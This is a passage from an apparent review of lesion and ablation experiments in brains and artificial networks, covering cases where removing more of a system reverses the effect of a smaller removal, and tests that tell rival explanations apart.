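Doctors have looked for a similar effect in people with hemispatial neglect, who after a stroke fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. Leisman, Machado and Melillo (2021), in *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood*, mention a patient whose neglect was corrected by later damage to a colliculus. A gentler approach is to patch the right eye, which may supply most of the left colliculus's direct input. The patch should help if the left colliculus is suppressing the right one. The studies that Smania and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results. In one, 13 of 26 patients improved significantly with the patch. In another, three of nine patients improved on at least one test and five got worse.

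### A balance between the hemispheres of mice

In *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied IOI, worked out a circuit of this kind in mice. Each mouse watched visual noise on a left and a right screen. When a striped pattern replaced the noise on one side, the mouse could earn water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. In some trials no pattern appeared, and any turn led to a two-second timeout.

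In 21 mice, the researchers used a virus to kill excitatory neurons on one side of the anterior cingulate area, a frontal region, before training. The mice learned to respond to changes on the side of the lesion but failed to learn the task for the other side. By the tenth day, undamaged mice responded correctly to 94.4% of changes on the left and 92.6% on the right. One-sided lesions in two other regions connected to the visual cortex only slowed learning.

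The team then used light in undamaged mice to silence the neurons that send fibres from this area to the other hemisphere. Silencing them on one side in 14 mice made detection worse on the opposite side and better on the same side. Activating them in nine other mice had the reverse effects.

These crossing fibres are excitatory, so they suppress the other hemisphere by exciting inhibitory neurons there. In brain slices, they drove PV+ inhibitory neurons more than 2.8 times as strongly as two other classes of inhibitory neuron. The PV+ neurons that receive this input mainly inhibit the neurons that send fibres back across. Each hemisphere therefore weakens the other's ability to suppress it, so a small lead in activity on one side tends to grow.

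The researchers compared one-sided and two-sided silencing by activating PV+ neurons, which inhibit the excitatory neurons around them. In five mice, silencing one side made detection worse on the opposite side and better on the same side. In six mice, silencing both sides did not significantly change detection or reaction time. Six mice are too few to rule out a small effect, but an effect as large as that of silencing one side would probably have shown up.

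Together, the two results suggest that the mice can detect changes without the anterior cingulate area, but that an imbalance between its two sides biases their responses. Someone who tried only the two-sided version might conclude that the area plays no part in the task, or, with only the one-sided version, that it is where the mouse detects changes on the opposite side.

The improvement on the silenced side suggests that each hemisphere interferes with the other even in an undamaged brain. Part Q also interferes in the undamaged P/Q network, but the interfering connection in Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network does so only after damage.

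The researchers used temporary silencing rather than lesions to test both sides together. They caution that other regions might compensate when both sides are inactive, which could make the bias seem to cancel. They could not rule this out because they measured only the animals' final behaviour.

They also tried to correct the bias in mice with one-sided lesions. During 12 days of training, six of these mice received a daily drug that activated PV+ neurons in the intact hemisphere. These six detected more changes on the affected side than untreated mice with the same lesion, and the benefit lasted after the treatment ended. The reported p-value for the training period, 2 × 10⁻³³, overstates the evidence, because its degrees of freedom imply that the calculation treated 324 daily scores from 27 mice as independent.

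### When damage to both sides is worse

Damage to the second side often makes a deficit much worse. Surgeons removed H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides, and patients who lose it on only one side usually have much milder memory problems. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) describe a similar contrast in the anterior temporal lobes, which support knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients with damage on one side score at or near normal on standard comprehension tests, even after surgery to remove the region, although they may take two to three times as long. Most patients with partial tissue loss on both sides are impaired.

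Schapiro and colleagues reproduced the contrast in an artificial network that learned to connect the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 objects. Information passed through two pools of hidden units, one for each hemisphere, with dense connections within each pool and sparse ones between them. The researchers removed a random share of connections from each pool, or twice that share from one pool, so the total damage was about equal. Across ten trained networks, two-sided damage impaired naming and word-picture matching much more than one-sided damage did, with or without retraining afterwards.

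One possible explanation is that the two pools hold the same information. To test this, the researchers ran undamaged networks and left some units out when comparing the resulting activity patterns. Whether the omitted units came from one pool or both made no reliable difference, so extra redundancy between the pools could not explain the result. The harm had to come from how the damage changed the signals of the remaining units.

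They explained this with a simpler network that has no feedback. To match a word with a picture, the network compares the pattern of activity that each produces in the hidden units. The measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose that it is 1 before the damage, and that a fraction r of the connections into one pool survives. Two things then happen on average:

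- The similarity within that pool falls to r, because the word and the picture lose different connections.
- The pool's signals shrink, so its weight in the overall similarity also falls to r, compared with 1 for the intact pool.

The overall similarity is the weighted average of the two pools:

one-sided damage: (1·1 + r·r) / (1 + r) = (1 + r²) / (1 + r)

If the same damage is spread evenly, each pool keeps a fraction R = (1 + r)/2 of its connections. Both pools then have similarity R and equal weight, so the overall similarity is R too.

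| Connections left in the damaged pool | Similarity, one-sided damage | Similarity, same damage spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.893 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 41.4% | 0.828 | 0.707 |
| 25% | 0.850 | 0.625 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.500 |

Removing only some of one pool's connections does more harm than removing all of them. The damage is worst when r is √2 − 1, or about 41.4%. Beyond that point, removing more connections from that pool raises the similarity, and removing all of them restores it completely.

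Simulations of the simpler network closely matched these formulas. However, similarity is not the same as accuracy, and the more realistic network with feedback did not recover as clearly. Schapiro and colleagues report that a related measure in that network fell as damage increased.

The weighted average also shows when a damaged part is worse than an absent one. Let the damaged part have similarity c and weight w, and let the rest of the network have similarity c₀ and weight 1. With the part present, the overall similarity is (c₀ + w·c)/(1 + w). Without it, the similarity is c₀. The difference that the part makes is

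w·(c − c₀) / (1 + w)

The damaged part does more harm than a missing one if c is lower than c₀, meaning that its signal is less accurate than the signal from the rest. The extra harm is small if c is close to c₀ or if the damaged part has become so weak that w is close to zero. It is greatest when the part sends a badly distorted signal at full strength.

If damage distorted the pool's signal without shrinking it, w would stay at 1 and the one-sided similarity would be (1 + r)/2, the same as for evenly spread damage. So in this model, the whole advantage of one-sided damage comes from the shrinking.

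A second removal can restore a behaviour only if the parts that remain can produce it. Sprague's cats could still use the colliculus on the side of the missing cortex, and the mice apparently had another way to detect changes. The network has no route that bypasses its two pools, so it can't work once both are gone.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Components of an artificial network can also compete for a shared output. Because a transformer normalises the residual stream, a component whose output shrinks loses influence to the others, as a damaged pool does. Zero ablation sets the component's weight w in the weighted average to zero, while resample ablation spoofs the signal by keeping it near its usual strength but making it wrong.

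Removing brain tissue can also cut fibres that pass through it, as Sprague's operations seem to have done. Ablating an attention head doesn't have this side effect, because the contributions of earlier components stay in the residual stream.

Brains also keep changing after an injury. Rafal reports that neglect caused by damage to the frontal eye fields, which help control voluntary eye movements, usually fades within days or weeks. Briefly disrupting this region in healthy volunteers did not slow their eye movements towards suddenly appearing targets, but patients with old lesions there were slower to look towards such targets on their good side. Rafal attributes this to a new balance between the colliculi that developed during recovery. A test on an old lesion therefore measures both the loss of the region and the brain's adaptation to it.

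Tissue around an injury may also stop working temporarily, for example because of swelling. Leisman and colleagues give its recovery as one reason why the visual field can widen soon after an injury. They also describe a patient whose brain was damaged before birth and whose visual fibres had grown around the damaged area to reach the cortex.

An ablated network does not recover in this way. If a second ablation restores a behaviour, it does so in the same forward pass, through connections the network already had.

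## When removing more reverses the result

In the game-playing network that Fakhar and Hilgetag studied, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself ruined play, but removing the whole neuron did no harm. That network had only 19 neurons, wired by an evolutionary algorithm. Khemais found a similar reversal in a small transformer trained in the ordinary way, on the recall task in which patching and ablation disagreed.

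### A transformer that has to decide whether to decode

Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, then a marker and one more token. In format A, the token is the key to look up. In format B, it is a coded key that the network must decode first. The code turns every key into a different key.

Suppose the prompt pairs key 3 with value 7 and key 5 with value 2, and the code turns 3 into 5. The right answer is 7 for both token 3 in format A and token 5 in format B. A network that never decodes gets format A right but answers 2 in format B, which Khemais calls the literal answer. A network that always decodes gets format B right, but in format A it gives the value of whichever key the code turns into 3, which is the inverted answer. Since each mistake produces a different wrong answer, a researcher can tell whether a damaged network has lost the ability to look up values or only the choice of when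 to decode.

Khemais studied five networks trained on this task, each with four layers of four attention heads, and all at least 95% accurate in both formats. Khemais patched each head and MLP block from a prompt in one format into a prompt in the other, and selected for ablation those that shifted the score at least a quarter of the way to its value on the donor prompt. The ablation removed only the few directions in which each selected component's output differed most between formats.

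The reversal occurred in a network called seed 44, after the random seed that set its starting weights. The partial ablation removed a single direction from the head.

| Removed | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 95% correct | at least 95% correct |
| One head | 93% inverted answers | 96.3% correct |
| The same head and the MLP block in its layer | 99.7% correct | 97.7% literal answers |

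Removing the head makes the network decode nearly every token, whatever the marker, but removing the MLP block as well makes it decode almost none. In each case the network still gets one format almost entirely right, which it could not do if it had lost the ability to look up values.

Someone who tested only format A would report that the second ablation had restored a lost ability, while someone who tested only format B would report that the network could do without the head but not without both the head and the MLP block. If the two formats are equally common, the network does about equally well after either removal, getting at most about 52% of prompts right without the head and 51% without both components. Removing the MLP block as well restored performance on format A but not the ability to choose between formats.

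### The collapse theorem

Khemais proves a theorem about when an ablation makes a network treat both formats alike. Let the score be the logit of the literal answer minus the logit of the decoded one. It should be positive in format A and negative in format B. Take one prompt in each format, with scores g_A and g_B, and suppose that the ablation subtracts q_A from the first and q_B from the second. Afterwards:

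- difference between the scores = (g_A − g_B) − (q_A − q_B)
- average of the scores = (g_A + g_B)/2 − (q_A + q_B)/2

After removal, both scores equal the original midpoint, (g_A + g_B)/2, if and only if the removed set carried the whole difference between the two prompts' scores and its contributions to those scores averaged zero. Khemais calls the second condition symmetry. When both conditions hold, the network treats the two prompts alike and gets exactly one of them wrong. It reads both literally if the midpoint is positive and decodes both if it is negative.

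The midpoint depends on the two prompts and the intact network, but not on which set the researcher removed. Any two sets that meet the conditions must therefore cause the same mistake when removed. In seed 44, removing the two sets caused opposite mistakes, so at least one set did not meet the conditions.

Trained networks never meet the conditions exactly, so Khemais also proves a version with tolerances. Both scores are certain to end up on the midpoint's side of zero if the midpoint is further from zero than the average shift plus half the remaining difference. Khemais checked this on 120 pairs of prompts for each of 39 sets of components, all the possible combinations in the five networks. The condition held in only 10% of cases, although both scores ended up on the midpoint's side in 44.5%. The condition is hard to satisfy because the midpoint averages a positive and a negative number,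 so it tends to be close to zero.

In seed 44, the guarantee applied to 71.7% of pairs for the head alone, the highest share for any of the 39 sets, but to only 0.8% for the head and MLP block together. The larger removal failed the symmetry condition because it shifted the average score by 6.3 when the midpoint was only 4.2 from zero. A shift of that size is enough to move both scores across zero and reverse the mistake.

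### Addition or interaction

The failed condition describes what happened to the scores without explaining why. The following invented scores come close to the measured averages:

| Removed | Format A score (should be positive) | Format B score (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | −12 |
| Head | −4 | −4 |
| Head and MLP block | +2 | +2 |

Two different networks could produce this table. In an additive network, the head adds 8 in format A and subtracts 8 in format B, the MLP block subtracts 6 in both, and everything else adds 2. The MLP block always pushes towards decoding, and this decides the answer once the head is removed. The P/Q network works this way.

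In an interacting network, the head adds 2 in format A and subtracts 14 in format B, and everything else again adds 2. The MLP block contributes nothing while the head is present but subtracts 6 when the head is removed, much as in the H/G network. The larger removal shifts the average by 6 in both networks, so the measured shift of 6.3 can't distinguish them.

Removing only the MLP block would distinguish the two networks. The scores would become +10 and −6 in the additive network and stay at +4 and −12 in the interacting one. Both networks would still answer both prompts correctly, so the researcher would have to record the scores as well as the answers. The example is simplified because it gives the MLP block the same effect in both formats, whereas Khemais selected components whose outputs differed between formats.

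Khemais offers both explanations. One passage concludes that the symmetry condition failed within the additive picture, while another traces the reversal to an interaction between the head and the MLP block. An interaction is plausible because the MLP block reads the residual stream just after the head has written to it. Let r be the vector that the block normally reads, h the part of it that came from the ablated direction, and g the function that the block computes, including the normalisation of its input. If the block itself is left in place, its output changes by

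g(r − h) − g(r)

A purely additive calculation leaves this change out. The change is zero when the researcher ablates only the MLP block, because h is then zero. Ablating the head usually changes whatever part of the block's output remains. Both removals in seed 44 included the head, so an interaction could have affected either one.

For small h, the change is roughly proportional to h, with an error that grows no faster than the square of h. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) derives an upper bound on that error from the network's weights. For these networks, the curvature used in the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest found in tests, so the bound is too loose to show how large the interaction in seed 44 was.

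The 39 sets included the MLP block alone, so the measurement that would distinguish the two explanations may already exist, but Khemais doesn't report that block's scores separately.

### How common the reversal is

Only one of the five networks showed both mistakes clearly. For each network, the table gives the highest rate of each mistake that Khemais found with two or three nested removals:

| Network | Inverted answers in format A | Literal answers in format B |
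|---|---|---|
| Instance 2 | 86% | 1% |
| Seed 11 | 41% | 47% |
| Seed 22 | 49% | 27% |
| Seed 33 | 87% | 20% |
| Seed 44 | 93% | 97.7% |

Khemais describes the other four as collapsing onto one reading but not the other. That fits instance 2 and seed 33. In seeds 11 and 22, each mistake occurred on fewer than half of the prompts, so neither seed collapsed completely onto even one reading.

Khemais then trained a smaller network, with three layers of three heads each, on a different task. Each prompt listed four pairs, and the marker showed whether to give the value for a key or the key for a value. Only two components passed the original selection threshold, so Khemais lowered it to get four, which can be combined into 15 sets. In eight cases among these sets, enlarging a removal reversed the mistake. In the clearest case, removing the first layer's MLP block pushed a pair of prompts one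 way, and removing a head in that layer as well pushed it the other way.

These eight cases are much weaker evidence than seed 44. They involved only two of the 60 prompt pairs tested. Four components give 50 ways of choosing a smaller set inside a larger one, so a reversal could have appeared in any of 3,000 combinations of nested sets and prompt pairs. Khemais did not compare the result with removals of random components. The second task shows that a reversal can happen outside the first task, but not that it is a regular feature of the network.

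Khemais also looked for a way to tell when addition would predict the answers badly. For each set, the interaction was the largest gap between the score predicted by addition and the network's score after its weights were edited. In the first 14 removals, addition predicted the answers well when the interaction was below 6.78 and badly when it was above 9.95, with no cases in between, so the interaction seemed to provide a usable threshold.

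The rule failed when Khemais applied it to all 39 sets on new prompts. Nine sets were exceptions to the rule, and seven fell into the range that had been empty. Three of the original 14 crossed the threshold only because the prompts were different. Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept a weaker claim, that larger interactions tend to go with worse predictions. The rank correlation was −0.83 across the 39 sets and −0.90 across the 15 sets in the second task.

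The sign of an interaction is harder to predict than its size. In the companion paper, Khemais split the interaction for each of the 18 sets that span more than one layer into a part arising within layers and a part arising between them. The typical size was 0.31 for the part within layers and 0.59 for the part between them, but only 0.30 for the total, so the two parts often cancelled. Khemais could not find a rule that predicts the sign of the part between layers from the effects of separate removals, and gave a mathematical reason to doubt that a simple one exists.

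The companion paper also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the IOI task. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais wrote two prompts with opposite correct answers and used patching to find six heads or MLP blocks that carried the difference. Zeroing all six left between 17% and 40% of the original difference between the two prompts' scores for four of the name pairs, and 76% for the fifth.

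For the three name pairs whose circuits contained both a head and an MLP block, Khemais also removed one of each, separately and together. The interaction ranged from 7% to 33% of the separate effects combined. These results show that a pretrained model can partly lose a distinction in the way the theorem describes. However, no larger removal in these results reversed the effect of a smaller one, so the evidence for reversal comes only from small networks trained for the purpose.

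### A layer that did more harm partly removed

An older experiment showed a reversal in the loss but not in the answers. In *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) tried to measure how useful each unit in VGG16, a 1,000-class image classifier, is for recognising a given class. Their measure, feature entropy, is low when a unit's strongest activations form a similar spatial pattern across images of that class, and high when the pattern varies.

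Zhao and Zhang tested the measure on one class by zeroing the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the lowest entropy. Accuracy on images of the class fell to zero after about 38 removals. The loss kept rising to a peak of 12.32, then fell to 8.71 once all the units were zeroed. They remark that the partly ablated layer was worse than one that outputs only zeros.

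The network had not regained any ability to recognise the class. With the whole layer at zero, no information about the image reaches the classifier, so it gives the same probabilities for every picture. A loss of 8.71 means the right class gets a probability of about 1 in 6,000. Since the average probability across 1,000 classes is 1 in 1,000, some other class must score higher, so accuracy stays at zero. The network was wrong both at the peak and at the end, but at the peak it gave the right class an even lower probability.

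The order of removal is a likely reason. When the units that best represent a class are removed first, the remaining units respond to other things and can still supply evidence for wrong answers. Removing them too eliminates that evidence. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. An order that removes the most useful units first is also more likely than a random one to produce such a peak. Zhao and Zhang compared their order with five others, based on measures such as the size of a unit's activations, but not with a random order.

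### Perfect accuracy with 96% of the units gone

Zhao and Zhang also removed the units in the opposite order, starting with those that seemed least useful for the class. Accuracy on that class rose from 0.54 to 1.0 when 96% of the units were gone, leaving about 20 of 512. Removing the last few then reduced it to zero.

This accuracy covers only images that belong to the class, so a classifier that gave every image that class's label would also score 1.0. Removing units that mainly support other classes makes the network less likely to choose those classes, and it may then give the favoured label to many images that belong to them.

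To see whether the gain was real, Zhao and Zhang repeated the procedure for all 1,000 classes and reported balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of the class's own images that the network recognises and the share of other images that it labels as something else. A network that always gives the same label scores 0.5. Averaged over the classes, balanced accuracy rose from 0.759 in the intact network to 0.945 in the ablated ones.

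That rules out the most trivial explanation. For the average to reach 0.945, both rates must average at least 0.89, so the remaining units do distinguish the class from most other images. But false alarms may still be very common. A network could recognise every image of its class and wrongly apply the label to 11% of the others. If every class has the same number of images, there are 999 times as many other images, so fewer than one in 100 uses of the label would be correct. A network with no false alarms that recognised 89% of its class would have the same balanced accuracy.

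The result also applies to a different task from the one the network learned. Each class had its own ablated network, and balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether that network could still tell the other 999 classes apart. Removing units in order of activation size gave 0.928, almost as much as feature entropy did, so the improvement doesn't depend much on the new measure. Zhao and Zhang also compare the curves' highest points. If they used the test images to choose the best stopping point for each class, that selection accounts for part of the gain.

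### Two subnetworks that seemed to compete

A second removal can make a network's answers look normal again without making them right. In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) built an image classifier from 24 small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. One central subnetwork connected to all the others. This design was based on a theory that the brain shares information through a common workspace. The classifier received each CIFAR-10 picture one pixel at a time and classified 62.6% of the test images correctly.

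Removing subnetwork 9 mainly stopped the classifier from recognising deer. Removing subnetwork 18 instead made the classifier label most animals "deer" and never "cat" or "dog". The obvious guess is that subnetwork 9 promotes the answer "deer" and subnetwork 18 inhibits it. If so, removing both should restore some balance.

Removing both brought the number of "deer" answers back to a normal level, but the network gave that answer for only 254 of the 1,000 deer. It still never answered "cat" or "dog", and it now labelled many more pictures "airplane". It had become poor at telling animals from vehicles, which no one would have predicted from the number of "deer" answers after either single removal.

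Ennis and colleagues then removed different kinds of connection separately. Cutting only the connections from subnetwork 18 to the final output had nearly the same effect on cats and dogs as removing the whole subnetwork. They conclude that the classifier needed subnetwork 18 to recognise those animals, and defaulted to "deer" when it couldn't recognise them. They found no sign of a signal meaning "not deer". The damage from the two removals largely added up, and their opposite errors in the number of "deer" answers happened to cancel.

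In seed 44, by contrast, 99.7% of format A answers were correct after the larger removal. The network must have found the correct value in each prompt, because matching the usual frequency of answers would not produce that accuracy.

### When removing more simply does more

Removing more components does not usually reverse the result, even when some of them respond in opposite ways. In Ranka and Chopra's illusion study, removing all 140 selected channels weakened the signal more than removing either of the two opposing groups alone.

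Graded ablation can also lower the margin steadily. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers, and the margin fell at every step even though the backup heads' output grew by 15% in total, compared with less than 1% for random heads.

None of these experiments meets all the conditions for a convincing reversal. Ranka and Chopra removed the full set, parts of it and random sets, but did not keep the set and remove everything else. Khemais removed every combination of the selected components, but no random components. Removing the whole set in seed 44 is a preserve-only test of the rest of the network, and it shows that the rest is sufficient for format A, but not what the head and the MLP block could do on their own.

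### Rival explanations for a reversal

Several explanations can fit three measurements: the intact network works, removing part of a set breaks it, and removing the whole set repairs it. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In seed 44, the network reverted to reading every token literally, and either opposing contributions or an interaction could have caused the change.

The first removal may distort the signal if it leaves other members of the set with unusual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues showed that setting a neuron to zero can push it well past the value it takes on an input with the opposite answer. Later components may then receive a strong false signal, and removing them would stop them from passing it on. If this happened, a replacement value chosen to do as little damage as possible should make the first removal less harmful and the second less beneficial.

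Another test is to retrain only the final readout, which turns the network's internal activity into an answer. If the activity still contains the answer in an unfamiliar form, a new readout should be able to recover it. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes this test on a recurrent network with an extra pathway modelled on the cerebellum. After the researchers disabled the pathway, retraining the readout recovered part of the lost accuracy on a delayed matching task but very little on a parity task, which asks whether a count is odd or even. A mismatched readout therefore couldn't explain most of the damage. Because the test involves relearning, it shows what information survives the ablation but not what the ablated network can do with it.

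Final normalisation rescales every contribution equally, so it cannot by itself turn a wrong answer into a right one. The networks in Khemais's main task have no final normalisation, but they normalise the input to each attention and MLP block. Removing a component can therefore still change what later blocks compute, by changing how their inputs are scaled. Fixing those scaling factors at their values in the intact network would test whether the reversal depends on them.

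When researchers search many nested sets and report the reversals they find, those reversals may well be due to chance. Testing the chosen sets on new inputs is one safeguard. A reversal also needs a different random baseline from the usual one, in which the researcher keeps the first part of the set removed and removes random components in place of the second part. If removing random components often restores the behaviour too, the effect isn't specific to the second part.

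| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| **Interference:** the remaining part does harm only once its partner is gone | Removing the remaining part from the intact network doesn't change the margin | Remove each part alone and both together, and record the margin each time |
| **Opposing signs:** the two parts push in opposite directions and their effects add | Removing the remaining part raises the margin by the same amount whether or not its partner is present | Use the same four conditions and check that the interaction is zero |
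| **Distorted message:** the remaining part passes on a false or garbled signal | The harm depends on the replacement value, and the remaining part's output leaves its normal range | Repeat with the least damaging constant, compare the outputs with normal ones, and retrain only the readout |
| **Shifted normalisation:** the removals change the scale of the signals that remain | The reversal disappears when the scale cannot change | Hold the scaling factors at their intact values |
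| **Fallback to a default answer:** the network stops making a distinction, and its fixed choice suits the tested inputs | Performance improves where the default is right and falls where it is wrong | Test inputs that need the other choice, and count every kind of answer |
| **Chance:** the reversal comes from noise or from searching many sets | It doesn't recur on new inputs, or random second removals restore the behaviour as often | Choose the sets on one group of inputs, test them on another, and replace the second part with random components |
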